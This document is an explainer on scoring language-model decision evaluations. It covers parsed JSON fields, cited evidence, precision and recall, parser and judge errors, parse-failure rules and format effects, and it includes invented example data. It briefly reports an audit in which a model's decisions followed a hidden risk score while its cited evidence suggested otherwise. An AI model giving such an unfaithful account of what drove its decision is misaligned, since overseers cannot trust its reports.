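# Scoring language-model decisions from parsed fields: correctness, cited evidence, nonexistent citations and confidence

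## What is scored when a model makes a decision

A decision evaluation tests how well a language model chooses among a few fixed options. The evaluator gives the model a case and the relevant evidence, then compares the model's choice with the correct one. Researchers have built such tests for detecting malicious software, monitoring cryptocurrency payments and diagnosing illness. In many of them, the model also lists the evidence it relied on and states how confident it is. When the reply puts the choice, evidence and confidence in separate named fields, a program can score it by fixed rules, so the same reply always gets the same score.

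Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as an input for an AI system plus grading logic for its output. Each attempt at a task is a trial. A model's output varies between trials, so its score can change even if identical replies always receive the same score. Evaluators therefore often run the same task several times.

### The decision record

The record of one decision consists of a case, an evidence packet, an answer key, the model's reply and a score. Suppose the case is a customer's request for a refund. The evidence packet is a numbered list of items, E1 to E8, including the receipt, the delivery date and the shop's returns policy. The model may cite only items on this list.

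All models being compared need to read the same packet. *MARS* (2026), a study of malware classification, builds each packet once and stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, which the program checks to confirm that every model received identical input. The rules for trimming long packets don't depend on the correct answer. The items also need fixed addresses. *SPIRE* (Rainey, Acar and Sezer, 2026) gives every element of a web page a stable identifier, so a citation can point to one paragraph or table cell.

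The answer key holds the correct decision. If annotators have marked the evidence items needed for that decision, the key also holds those items, called the reference evidence set. A good key is hard to write, and Anthropic advises evaluators to use tasks on which two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict.

The reply is a structured output, meaning one that must follow a stated format. The usual format is JSON, which pairs field names with values:

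```json
{
  "decision": "reject",
  "evidence": ["E4", "E9"],
  "confidence": 0.95
}
```

A parsed field is a named part of the reply that a program reads without interpreting prose. A schema formally describes the fields and their permitted values. For this reply, it would allow "approve", "reject" or "insufficient" under "decision", a list of identifiers under "evidence" and a number from 0 to 1 under "confidence". The sample schema in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives every field a type, marks the fields as required and forbids any others.

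Some services constrain the model's output to the schema as the model writes. In OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a model from August 2024 followed the schema every time with this feature on, while an older model did so in under 40% of cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) used a strict schema with three fields for a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a yes-or-no judgment on whether the case needed more information. All 135 replies were readable. Other evaluations have parse failures, which are replies whose required fields the scorer cannot read.

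### What a program can and cannot check

Given the reply above, a program can check that "reject" is a permitted decision and whether it matches the key. It can look up E4 in the packet and in the reference evidence set. It can also detect that E9 does not exist, since the packet stops at E8. If the schema also asks for quotations, the program can check those too. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) requires every quotation to be a verbatim part of a numbered sentence, which a simple text search can confirm.

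None of this establishes that the evidence supports the decision, since even an exact quotation can be irrelevant. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of reasoning over patient records, therefore measures the record identifiers in a report separately from whether the cited records support the claims. For the second measure, a language model classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two human reviewers divided 96 replies between them and rated whether the cited sources supported the answer fully, partially or not at all, regardless of whether the answer was correct. With a reference evidence set, annotators decide once, in advance, which items matter, and the program only compares lists.

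A program also cannot tell from the reply what produced the decision. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) audited a system in which a language model reviews cryptocurrency transactions and sees a numerical risk score beside the evidence. The auditors kept the evidence identical to the byte, changed the score from 0.10 to 0.90, and measured how much more often the model flagged the transaction. The model could decide from readable evidence, but its decision followed the score when it saw the anonymous features that the system normally supplied. The "evidence" field is thus the model's account of what it relied on, and a perfect match with the reference set does not prove that the model relied on that evidence.

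A program can confirm that 0.95 in the confidence field is a valid number, but one reply is not enough to judge whether 0.95 was the right confidence to state. Judging that requires comparing stated confidence with the share of correct decisions across many replies.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A deterministic scorer is a program that uses no language model and always gives the same reply the same score. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's reply. Anthropic recommends deterministic scorers where possible and model judges where necessary. Deterministic scorers are fast and cheap, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended answers, but they cost more, their verdicts vary, and they need to be checked against human graders.

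The simplest deterministic rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to the key. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends it for clear-cut categories such as positive, negative and neutral. It works less well for numbers. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic discusses, Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, in part because the grader penalised 96.12 when the correct answer was listed as 96.124991…. Researchers fixed this and other faults, including ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and gave the model a less constrained setup. The score then rose to 95%, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from the change in grading rounded numbers.

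Fixed rules require someone to settle the awkward cases in advance. *EviSearch* (2026), which extracts results from reports of clinical trials, set seven conventions before scoring any system. For example, a percentage may differ from the answer key by one percentage point or by a relative two percent. "Not reached" counts as a finding rather than a blank, and a blank in a yes-or-no column counts as "No". EviSearch still uses a judge, which would otherwise have had to settle each point as it arose. A decision field with three permitted words avoids most of these problems.

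Scoring involves more interpretation when language models also read the replies. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), one model call extracts the answer and the confidence from a free-text reply, and for open-ended questions another decides whether the answer means the same as the answer key. An error in either call can change the score of the same reply. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests whether records of an AI agent's actions contain enough evidence to answer questions about its decisions. It scores by fixed rules, and a model judge is optional. Anyone who adds one must report the model family, the prompt version, how often the judge's output was malformed and how much its verdicts varied across repeated runs.

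### Primary and secondary outcomes

A reply with three fields can be scored in many ways, and an evaluator who picks a measure after seeing the results can often find one on which a favoured model leads. Clinical research has long had a remedy for this. Researchers must choose their measures before a study begins and write them into its protocol, according to *Study outcome measurement*, a page from NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health. UMass Chan Medical School's *How is the outcome/success of a clinical trial measured?* defines the primary outcome as the measure that researchers rank as most important for judging the treatment. Secondary outcomes add information and help to interpret the main finding.

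Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, applied this practice in a test of 28 models on Australian clinical rules. A plan written before the first run specified one question, whether the leading model's accuracy was measurably below or above a threshold. Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing results from an earlier release, and disclosed the change. The latest result is undecided at both thresholds, so the change did not affect it, but readers could not have known this without the disclosure.

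A primary outcome should also not depend on a grader's interpretation, which can bias results in clinical trials. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* defines an outcome as subjective if an observer exercises judgment in assessing it or the patient reports it. It cites a review in which assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% compared with assessors who did not know. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* considers such bias unlikely when the outcome is death, which leaves little room for interpretation. The size of the bias is less certain than the 36% figure suggests. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found a negligible difference in studies that analysed objective and subjective outcomes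 together, but exaggeration in those that looked at subjective outcomes alone. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence as low certainty when it comes from comparing different trials, and moderate certainty when it comes from comparing assessors within the same trial.

These findings concern people and do not show that a model judge has the same bias. The practical reason to use a deterministic primary outcome is that anyone with the saved replies and the key can recompute it and get the same number. The key and the scoring rules still depend on human judgment, but people made those judgments before they knew which model would benefit. Measures that need a judge can still serve as secondary outcomes.

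### Precision and recall

Scoring a decision takes one comparison, but scoring a list of cited evidence takes two, because the list can include items that don't belong and omit items that do. Suppose a shopper has a list of five items and buys four items, three of which are on the list. Precision is the share of the purchases that were on the list, 3/4 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the list that the shopper bought, 3/5 or 0.60.

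Either figure is easy to raise at the expense of the other. Buying one item from the list and going home gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.20, while buying the entire shop gives a recall of 1 and a precision near zero. Evaluators therefore often combine the two in the F1 score, which is low if either part is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the shopper this is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67.

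### Why accuracy alone is too little

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the answer key. A correct decision gets full credit even if the model based it on irrelevant evidence, and that model may get another case wrong when the same kind of evidence supports the wrong answer.

Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorSIPS*, measured decisions and evidence in the same replies. They gave seven models synthetic interviews of the kind clinicians use to assess the risk of psychosis, and asked for one JSON object with the decisions and the numbers of the transcript turns that supported them. The best F1 was 0.930 for deciding whether an interview showed clear psychotic-level symptoms, and 0.290 for the cited turns. Part of that gap arises because the reference set lists only the patient's turns. The prompt did not include this restriction, and a model that cited the interviewer's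 question along with the patient's answer lost precision. On a more lenient measure, grounded correctness, which requires a correct value and at least one cited turn from the reference set, no model reached 0.18. Both wrong values and wrong citations lower this score. The three strongest models' citations were more often imprecise than baseless, with only 6% to 9% of items combining a stated value with no matching turn.

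A model can also cite evidence that does not exist. A program easily catches this if it checks the cited identifiers before anything alters them. The program used by Oliveira and colleagues converts cited turn numbers to valid ones before scoring, which may hide citations of nonexistent turns.

A correct decision may be a guess. A model choosing at random among three permitted decisions is right a third of the time, and accuracy counts a correct decision the same whether the model stated a confidence of 0.35 or 0.95. Stated confidence matters most when the decision is wrong because, as Nazzal points out, a wrong answer that signals doubt still leaves room for human review. The model in that study was right on 93.5% of the cases that had a correct diagnosis. But on nine trials with conflicting signs of moderate Alzheimer-type decline, it was right only four times, with an average confidence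 of 72.8%. Nine trials are few, but the overall accuracy did not show this problem.

### Ten invented replies

The data below are invented. Each case has its own packet of eight items, E1 to E8. The JSON reply shown earlier is for case 5.

| Case | Correct decision | Reference evidence | Model's decision | Cited | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | E1 E4 E6 | approve | E1 E4 | 0.95 |
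| 2 | reject | E2 E5 | reject | E2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | reject | E3 E8 | approve | E1 E3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | approve | E2 E6 | approve | E2 E6 E7 | 0.80 |
| 5 | reject | E4 E5 | reject | E4 E9 | 0.95 |
| 6 | insufficient | none | reject | E2 E11 | 0.60 |
| 7 | approve | E1 E2 | approve | E1 | 0.70 |
| 8 | reject | E6 | reply cannot be parsed | – | – |
| 9 | insufficient | none | insufficient | none | 0.50 |
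| 10 | approve | E3 E7 | reject | E5 | 0.60 |

"Insufficient" is a decision like the other two. A model that gives it states that the packet does not settle the case, and that statement can be right or wrong. A model that declines to answer makes no such statement. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of models that check factual claims, also has a separate verdict for claims that the evidence does not settle. Epstein scores "the evidence is insufficient" as the correct answer where a clinical guideline gives no directive. In the table, the model earns credit for "insufficient" in case 9 and loses credit in case 6, where it rejects a request that the packet could not decide.

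Six of the ten decisions are correct: cases 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Cases 1 and 5 count equally towards this total and have the same confidence, although one of the two items cited in case 5 does not exist.

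## Reading a decision out of free text

Case 8 in the table is a parse failure, so it has no decision to score. A strict schema prevents most such failures, though requiring a format may affect the answer. Many evaluations instead let the model write prose and ask only that it finish with a line such as "Final answer:". A program called a parser must then find the decision in the text so the scorer can compare it with the key. The final score alone doesn't show whether an error came from the parser or the model.

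### A parser error that looked like a finding

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied whether models recover from a wrong answer given earlier in a conversation. They compared the model's accuracy with and without an inserted wrong answer, which they call a hint. Part of the work was a synthetic test of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 100 questions, each with two versions of the underlying record. The model answered each version twice without a hint and twice with one, which gave 400 replies per condition.

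In one test, a wrong hint had no effect on the model's accuracy, but a parsing error made it appear to lower accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. The parser marked 154 of the 400 replies without a hint as correct, and none of the 400 with a wrong hint. When the researchers read the replies, they found that every one marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, "[S1]". The prompt had asked for this marker, but the parser kept it as part of the answer, so the answer didn't match the key. When the researchers deleted the marker and ran the same parser again, it marked all 800 replies correct.

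This is worse than random noise because the parser's errors depended on the condition. If the parser had rejected correct replies at random, at the same rate in both conditions, both accuracies would have fallen by about the same amount, and the difference between them would have stayed close to zero. Random rejection can hide part of a real effect, but it doesn't create one on average, and a larger sample reduces the uncertainty it adds. Here the model attached the marker to 246 of the 400 replies without a hint and to all 400 with one, which accounts for the entire 38.5-point difference in accuracy. A larger sample would only have made the false result look more certain. The result was also believable, because the study set out to measure a loss of accuracy after a wrong hint.

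Pagadala and colleagues report this test only as an example of a scoring error, and their main results do not depend on it. But the same kind of error can occur wherever the conditions being compared differ in format. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models through an API (a connection for programs) and through the providers' chatbot websites. The websites add formatting, citations and buttons to a reply, while the API returns raw text. A parser that misread any of these additions would have lowered the websites' scores. Wang and colleagues therefore reduced the website replies to plain text and scored both sets with the same procedure.

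### How a cascade of patterns picks an answer

Most parsers rely on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a string of characters, such as "the word Decision, a colon, then one of three permitted words". A cascade is an ordered list of these patterns. The program tries the strictest one first and moves to a looser one only if it finds nothing. An invented cascade for the refund cases might work like this:

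1. Find a line that begins with "Decision:" followed by "approve", "reject" or "insufficient".
2. If there is none, find "I would" or "the decision is" followed by one of those words.
3. If there is none, take the last of the three words anywhere in the reply.
4. If none of them appears, record a parse failure.

Suppose the model writes, "I would approve this if the customer had kept the receipt, but there is none," then puts "Decision: reject" in bold on a new line. In the raw text, that line begins with an asterisk that marks the bold type, so step 1 misses it. Step 2 finds "I would approve" and records "approve", so step 3, which would have found the right word, never runs. The program reports no parse failure, and the evaluator sees a wrong decision that the model did not make.

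Strict patterns can reject good answers because of their formatting. In experiments with search agents, Pagadala and colleagues used a scorer that accepted only lines beginning with "Exact answer:". Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, put that line in bold in 23 of its 203 completed runs, and the scorer rejected all 23.

Loose patterns accept text that isn't an answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, Primus-Merged replied to multiple-choice questions with explanations, and the parser took the first answer letter it found in each. The model scored 48 percentage points below comparable models. The evaluation on another benchmark, SecEval, limited replies to five tokens, the short units of text that models produce. The service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of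 at least 16, so every request failed. The parser searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough accidental matches to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

A pattern can also match text in the wrong part of a reply. In one task in the audit, the prompt tells the model to give the severity of a software vulnerability as a string of codes on the last line. The benchmark's parser instead takes the last such string anywhere in the reply. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same replies. The rules gave different results for 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of them matched a string.

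Even when the parser extracts a correct answer, the scorer can mark it wrong because its wording differs from the key. Pagadala and colleagues had an AI model review 12 Nemotron replies that the scorer had marked wrong although Nemotron had received the decisive evidence. Six of them gave the correct number with a unit or description, such as "115 students" where the key listed only "115". Counting those six would raise the number of correct replies from 24 to 30 out of 36. The reviewing model knew the outcomes, so the count of six is less reliable than one from a blind review. Evaluators try to prevent such errors by cleaning up answers before comparing them, but each rule covers only the variations its author foresaw. For a set of school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues remove commas, currency symbols and trailing zeros, which turns "$18.00" into "18" but would leave "115 students"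 unchanged.

### How often patterns fail

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements. The study tested 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks and told every model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. Llama-3 70B gave unreadable final answers to more than 60% of the mathematics problems, and Qwen-3 32B to about 20%. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, medium-sized and large models often had failure rates near zero. Larger models usually failed less often, so size does not explain the result for Llama-3 70B.

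The study also separates credit lost because the parser finds no answer from credit lost because the answer it finds doesn't match the key. The table shows how many percentage points each problem moved the pattern-based score away from the reference score.

| Model | Task | No answer found | Answer found but matched wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 |
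| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | questions about a passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | multiple choice | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Gemma-3 27B followed the required format almost perfectly on the passage questions but still lost 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses mostly to wordy answers that do not match a short reference. Scores can therefore be wrong even when few answers fail to parse. The multiple-choice results matter most for decision evaluations, in which the model also picks from a few fixed options. On the multiple-choice tasks, pattern-based scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B by almost 18 places among the 36 models and raised Gemma-3 4B by about six.

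The reference scores in this study come from a model judge. The researchers checked that judge against 3,212 annotations by 11 people and found 97.5% agreement. An error rate of 2.5% is too small to account for losses of 20 or 30 points.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares pattern matching with human grading. The developers took 100 questions from each of four tests and had a person grade three models' replies against the answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, pattern matching gave Gemma-3 27B 80% and Qwen-3 32B 79%, a difference of one question. The human check gave Gemma 80% and Qwen 85%. Pattern matching scored Gemma correctly but missed some of Qwen's right answers, because Gemma followed the requested format more closely. The error was much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where pattern matching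 gave Llama-3.3 70B 57% and the human check gave it 92%.

### Letting a model read the reply

A language model can extract the answer from a reply whether it appears in bold, in a box or in the middle of a sentence. It can also judge whether that answer is correct, and evaluators often combine the two jobs. Extraction requires only the reply and perhaps the list of options, while judging also requires the answer key.

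When a decision has three permitted values, a model only needs to extract the decision from the reply. It returns "approve", "reject" or "insufficient", and a program compares that word with the answer key. The evaluator can save the extracted word, and anyone can check it against the reply without knowing the correct decision. An extractor that never sees the key also cannot be biased towards it when a reply is ambiguous. A model needs to judge the answer when a correct one can take many forms. Wang and colleagues extract multiple-choice and numerical answers with a cascade of patterns backed by a model, and use a model to grade free-form factual answers in one step. Berriche and colleagues use a single model call to extract and grade the answer. This is simpler, but a wrong verdict can then come from misreading the reply or from misapplying the key.

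There is strong evidence for using a capable model when there is a key to compare with. In *EuroLLM-22B*, the developers averaged the verdicts of three model judges on whether each reply matched the key. The correlation between the judges and the human checker was at least 0.967 for every combination of model and test, while for pattern matching it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. On GSM8K, pattern matching gave Llama-3.3 70B a score of 57%, whereas the judges gave it 92.3%, close to the human figure of 92%. These results do not show that a model can judge equally well whether cited evidence supports a statement.

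Wang and colleagues extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies, and their human reviewers agreed with the extractor on 98.7% of 1,280 items. On most tests, however, the reviewers looked only at answers that the procedure had marked wrong or failed to extract, so they could find correct answers marked wrong, like those in the synthetic hint test, but not wrong answers marked correct.

A model judge can be more or less accurate than patterns, depending on the model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested judges of many sizes. On replies to MMLU questions, patterns agreed with the reference labels 88.1% of the time, compared with 98.6% for Qwen-3 14B and 50.2%, close to chance, for the much smaller Qwen-3 0.6B. JudgeLM 33B, a model built for grading, agreed 66.6% of the time. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not improve their accuracy. The researchers also trained a small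 classifier on about a million labelled replies. It reached 98.5% on MMLU and took about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor.

One way to save money is to try patterns first and call a model only when none matches. In the same study, this recovered little of the lost accuracy. On multiple-choice tasks, patterns alone agreed with the reference labels 88.8% of the time, patterns with the classifier as a fallback 90.5%, and the classifier alone 97.7%. The fallback runs only after a parse failure, so it can't correct a wrong answer that the patterns extracted. Any cascade that ends with a model has the same limit, so the design of the earlier patterns matters even when the final extraction rate is close to 100%.

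Judges can also be biased towards certain models, particularly themselves or their relatives. Pagadala and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their main judge but gave its own replies to Gemma-4 31B, and they did not tell either judge which model had written a reply or whether that model had received a hint. Hiding whether there was a hint is a useful safeguard, although a judge may still infer it from the reply. The judges in *EuroLLM-22B* included a larger Qwen-3 model, which helped to grade Qwen-3 32B. Across the four tests, the judges' average differed from the human score by −1 to +2 points for Qwen-3 32B and by 0 to +2 for Gemma-3 27B. These differences show no sign of favouritism towards Qwen, but samples of 100 questions could easily miss a small bias.

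Providers also update hosted judge models, so the same reply may receive a different verdict next year. Berriche and colleagues recommend fixing the judge model, its prompt and its settings, and recording the exact model name and time of each run for hosted models under test. They also checked their judge against a second, independent one, and the two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. The choice between those two judges is therefore unlikely to have affected the results, but both could make the same mistake. An evaluator who saves the replies can run a new judge on them and measure how many verdicts change.

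The judge's output can also be unreadable. Pagadala and colleagues count such a case as a failure by the tested model, so a fault in the judge lowers the model's score. Berriche and colleagues leave out a case when the call to the judge fails, but count an empty or unreadable reply from the tested model as incorrect. Their rule separates the judge's faults from the model's, provided that judge failures are rare and not concentrated in one model's replies.

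### What to do with a parse failure

When the scorer cannot parse a reply, the evaluator can count it as wrong, exclude it, ask the model again, or repair the text by a fixed rule. Among the ten replies, this choice affects only case 8, where the correct decision is "reject".

| Rule | Treatment of case 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | incorrect | 6/10 = 60% |
| Exclude | left out | 6/9 = 66.7% |
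| Retry or repair, giving "reject" | correct | 7/10 = 70% |
| Retry or repair, giving another decision | incorrect | 6/10 = 60% |

Suppose two models each decide ten cases and get six right, but the first gives only nine readable replies while the second gives ten. If unreadable replies count as wrong, both models score 60%. If the evaluator excludes unreadable replies, the first model scores 66.7% and leads by 6.7 points, although only the second answered every case.

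In real evaluations the gap can be far larger. Berriche and colleagues describe a benchmark task in which the model must name the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, and unreadable replies are excluded from the score. Gemma-4 gave only two readable replies to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so its official score was 100.0%. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong gives 0.2%. When the auditors reran the model with standardised settings and a model judge, it scored 70.9%. Neither rule came close to that figure because the parser could not read 998 of the original replies.

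Another benchmark also excluded unreadable replies on a task where models predict the severity of vulnerabilities, and this affected nine of the ten models. When the auditors rescored the same replies and gave each unreadable one the worst possible result, the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points, and one fell by 85.4.

Excluding failed replies distorts a comparison most when failures are more common in some conditions than in others. In their main experiment, Pagadala and colleagues gave models different amounts of evidence. Qwen3.5 failed to give a usable answer in 11.0% of replies when it had no evidence and 0.4% when it had complete evidence. Most of the failures without evidence occurred because the model reached its length limit. Pagadala and colleagues kept every failure in the total. Excluding them would have meant comparing nearly all the replies with complete evidence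 to a selected part of those without evidence.

Excluding a question for both sides whenever either side fails keeps the comparison on the same questions, so one side can't drop hard questions that the other keeps. Wang and colleagues do this in their main comparison of APIs and websites. The remaining questions may still be easier than the full set.

Counting replies without a readable decision as wrong suits an evaluation that measures how often a system delivers a correct decision. For example, a shop that passes the model's reply to a refund program cannot use a correct decision if the program is unable to read it. In one experiment, Pagadala and colleagues gave two search agents the decisive passage at the start. Nemotron produced a correct, readable answer in 21 of 52 runs (40%), and Qwen3.5 in 44 of 50 (88%). Among readable answers alone, Nemotron was right in 21 of 26 (81%) and Qwen3.5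 in 44 of 46 (96%). Excluding the runs without readable answers would shrink the gap between the models from about 48 percentage points to about 15. In 19 of Nemotron's 26 runs without a readable answer, the model kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no text, so parsing did not cause most of these failures.

A retry can recover an answer, but it may also give the model a second attempt at the problem. If the evaluator reruns the question, models with poor formatting get more attempts than models that answered properly the first time. Pagadala and colleagues limited this advantage in their main experiment by keeping the first reply in the conversation, asking only for the final answer, and allowing one extra turn of up to 512 tokens. In one of their main results, models repeated a confidently stated wrong hint in 9.1% of replies even when they had passages containing the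 answer. To check whether the extra turn mattered, they excluded the replies that had needed it, and the rate was still 9.1%.

Repair changes only the text around the model's answer. Removing the asterisks from bold answer lines raised the number of Nemotron's correct runs with the decisive passage from 21 to 25 of 52 but did not reverse any comparison. In the synthetic test, removing the source marker eliminated the entire result. Evaluators usually discover that a repair is needed after seeing the scores, so repairing carries the same risk of favouring one model as choosing a measure at that point. Pagadala and colleagues applied each repair to all the replies in the affected analysis and reported the repaired scores beside the originals.

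The evaluator should report the number of parse failures for each model and condition along with the accuracy. That count would not have exposed the source-marker error, because the parser had found an answer in every reply it marked wrong. The researchers discovered the error only by reading those replies.

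## Whether a required format changes the answer

A model that has to write JSON may reach a different decision than it would in prose. The score then reflects the format as well as the model's judgment, even if the scorer reads the reply correctly. Researchers have disputed the size and cause of this effect since 2024.

### The 2024 experiment

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared four ways of getting an answer from a model:

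- The model reasons and answers in free text.
- The prompt asks for JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field, but nothing enforces this.
- A setting called JSON mode forces the output to be valid JSON.
- The model answers in free text, and a second request converts that answer to JSON.

Three tasks required reasoning: solving GSM8K mathematics problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. Four others were classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient. The main comparison covered five models, all now old, and used nine versions of each prompt. The table gives some of the average accuracies, in percent.

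| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | mathematics | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | mathematics | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | mathematics | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | last letters | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | last letters | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | diagnosis | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | diagnosis | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

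Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats hurt reasoning but can help classification, perhaps because they narrow the range of possible answers. But Gemini did better on the last-letters reasoning task when the prompt requested JSON, and Llama 3 8B did worse in JSON mode on one classification task.

Field order explains the near-zero scores on last letters, at least for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In JSON mode, all of its replies put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from left to right, so it gave its answer before it wrote any reasoning. The refund reply shown earlier has a similar weakness, since "decision" comes first and there is no reasoning field.

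Parse failures explain some of the other losses. Tam and colleagues argue that parse failures were not the main cause, and point to Llama 3 8B, which lost 42 points on the last-letters task although only 0.15% of its JSON replies were unreadable. But Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt requested JSON, and 60% of those replies were unreadable. For that model, parse failures could account for nearly the whole loss.

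The result also depended on how the researchers extracted answers from the free text. They used Claude 3 Haiku, and in a separate check they compared it with a pattern that looked for "The final answer is" followed by a number. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo's free-text answers scored 43.7% with the pattern and 75.5% with Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 49.3% when asked for JSON, so an evaluator who used the pattern would have concluded that JSON improved its mathematics.

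### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is the technique that makes a model follow a schema. A model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then intervenes:

1. It works out which tokens the schema allows next, given the text so far.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It renormalises the rest, which means dividing each remaining probability by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
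4. It selects a token from those that remain and returns to step 1.

Suppose a model is deciding a refund case where the correct decision is "approve". The schema requires the decision straight away, and the model has three candidate tokens. One of them, "The", would begin an explanation.

| Next token | Original probability | Allowed by the schema | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | no | 0 |
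| reject | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 |
| approve | 0.20 | yes | 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40 |

Suppose also that 90% of the explanations would end in "approve". Without the constraint, the model approves with probability 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.65. With the constraint, that probability is 0.40, so the more likely decision changes from "approve" to "reject". The constraint changes the outcome by removing the explanation, not by favouring "reject", since the ratio of "reject" to "approve" among answers given without an explanation is 3 to 2 in both cases.

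Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint cannot lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must stay the same, and the schema must allow the correct answer. Under those conditions:

probability with the constraint = original probability ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step of writing the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability of that answer. In the refund example there is one step, Z is 0.50, and the probability of writing "approve" immediately rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The model still becomes less likely to approve overall, because the constraint removed the reasoning that the proof holds fixed. The proof therefore supports applying a constraint after the model has finished reasoning, but does not show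 that applying one from the first token is harmless.

### The reply from the makers of Outlines

In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a reply to Tam and colleagues. The company's business is structured output, so it had an interest in the result, but anyone can check its main objection against the saved prompts. Kurt showed that the free-text and JSON-mode prompts were unequal. On the last-letters task, the free-text prompt spelled out the expected form of the answer, while the JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields.

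Kurt also rescored one set of saved free-text replies from Llama 3 8B. The score was 35% using a strict pattern, 57% using Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% using a longer list of patterns. Kurt wrote the longer list after reading these replies, so it might do less well on new ones.

Kurt then reran the last-letters task with a prompt that described the JSON fields, put reasoning first and included a worked example. Llama 3 8B scored 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it, a difference of about six answers out of 150. This suggests that enforcing the format did no harm, but both conditions used JSON, so the result does not show whether JSON is worse than prose. Unconstrained prose scored 66% in a separate run, but the JSON prompt was better prepared, so Kurt's own objection about unequal prompts applies to that comparison.

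dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* calls the reply compelling, yet still holds that a required format can lower performance.

### What newer experiments found

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format in the prompt separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for replies in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. When a reply broke the format, they still looked for the answer in it, so a missing bracket did not automatically count as a wrong answer.

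The six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Most of the loss came from requesting the format. Constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not recover the lost accuracy.

The effect varied by task. Lee and colleagues made 48 comparisons for each task and found a statistically significant change in 41 for mathematics, 28 for logic puzzles and 7 for science. The logic and science questions were multiple choice, which is closer to a decision evaluation. The science count is low partly because that test had only 198 questions, while the others had 500 each.

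Lee and colleagues first measured an average drop of 10.1 points in mathematics when replies had to follow a format, but their fixed-rule scorer missed correct answers more often in formatted replies than in free text. With a model judge, the drop was 6.6 points, so about a third of the original drop came from the scorer.

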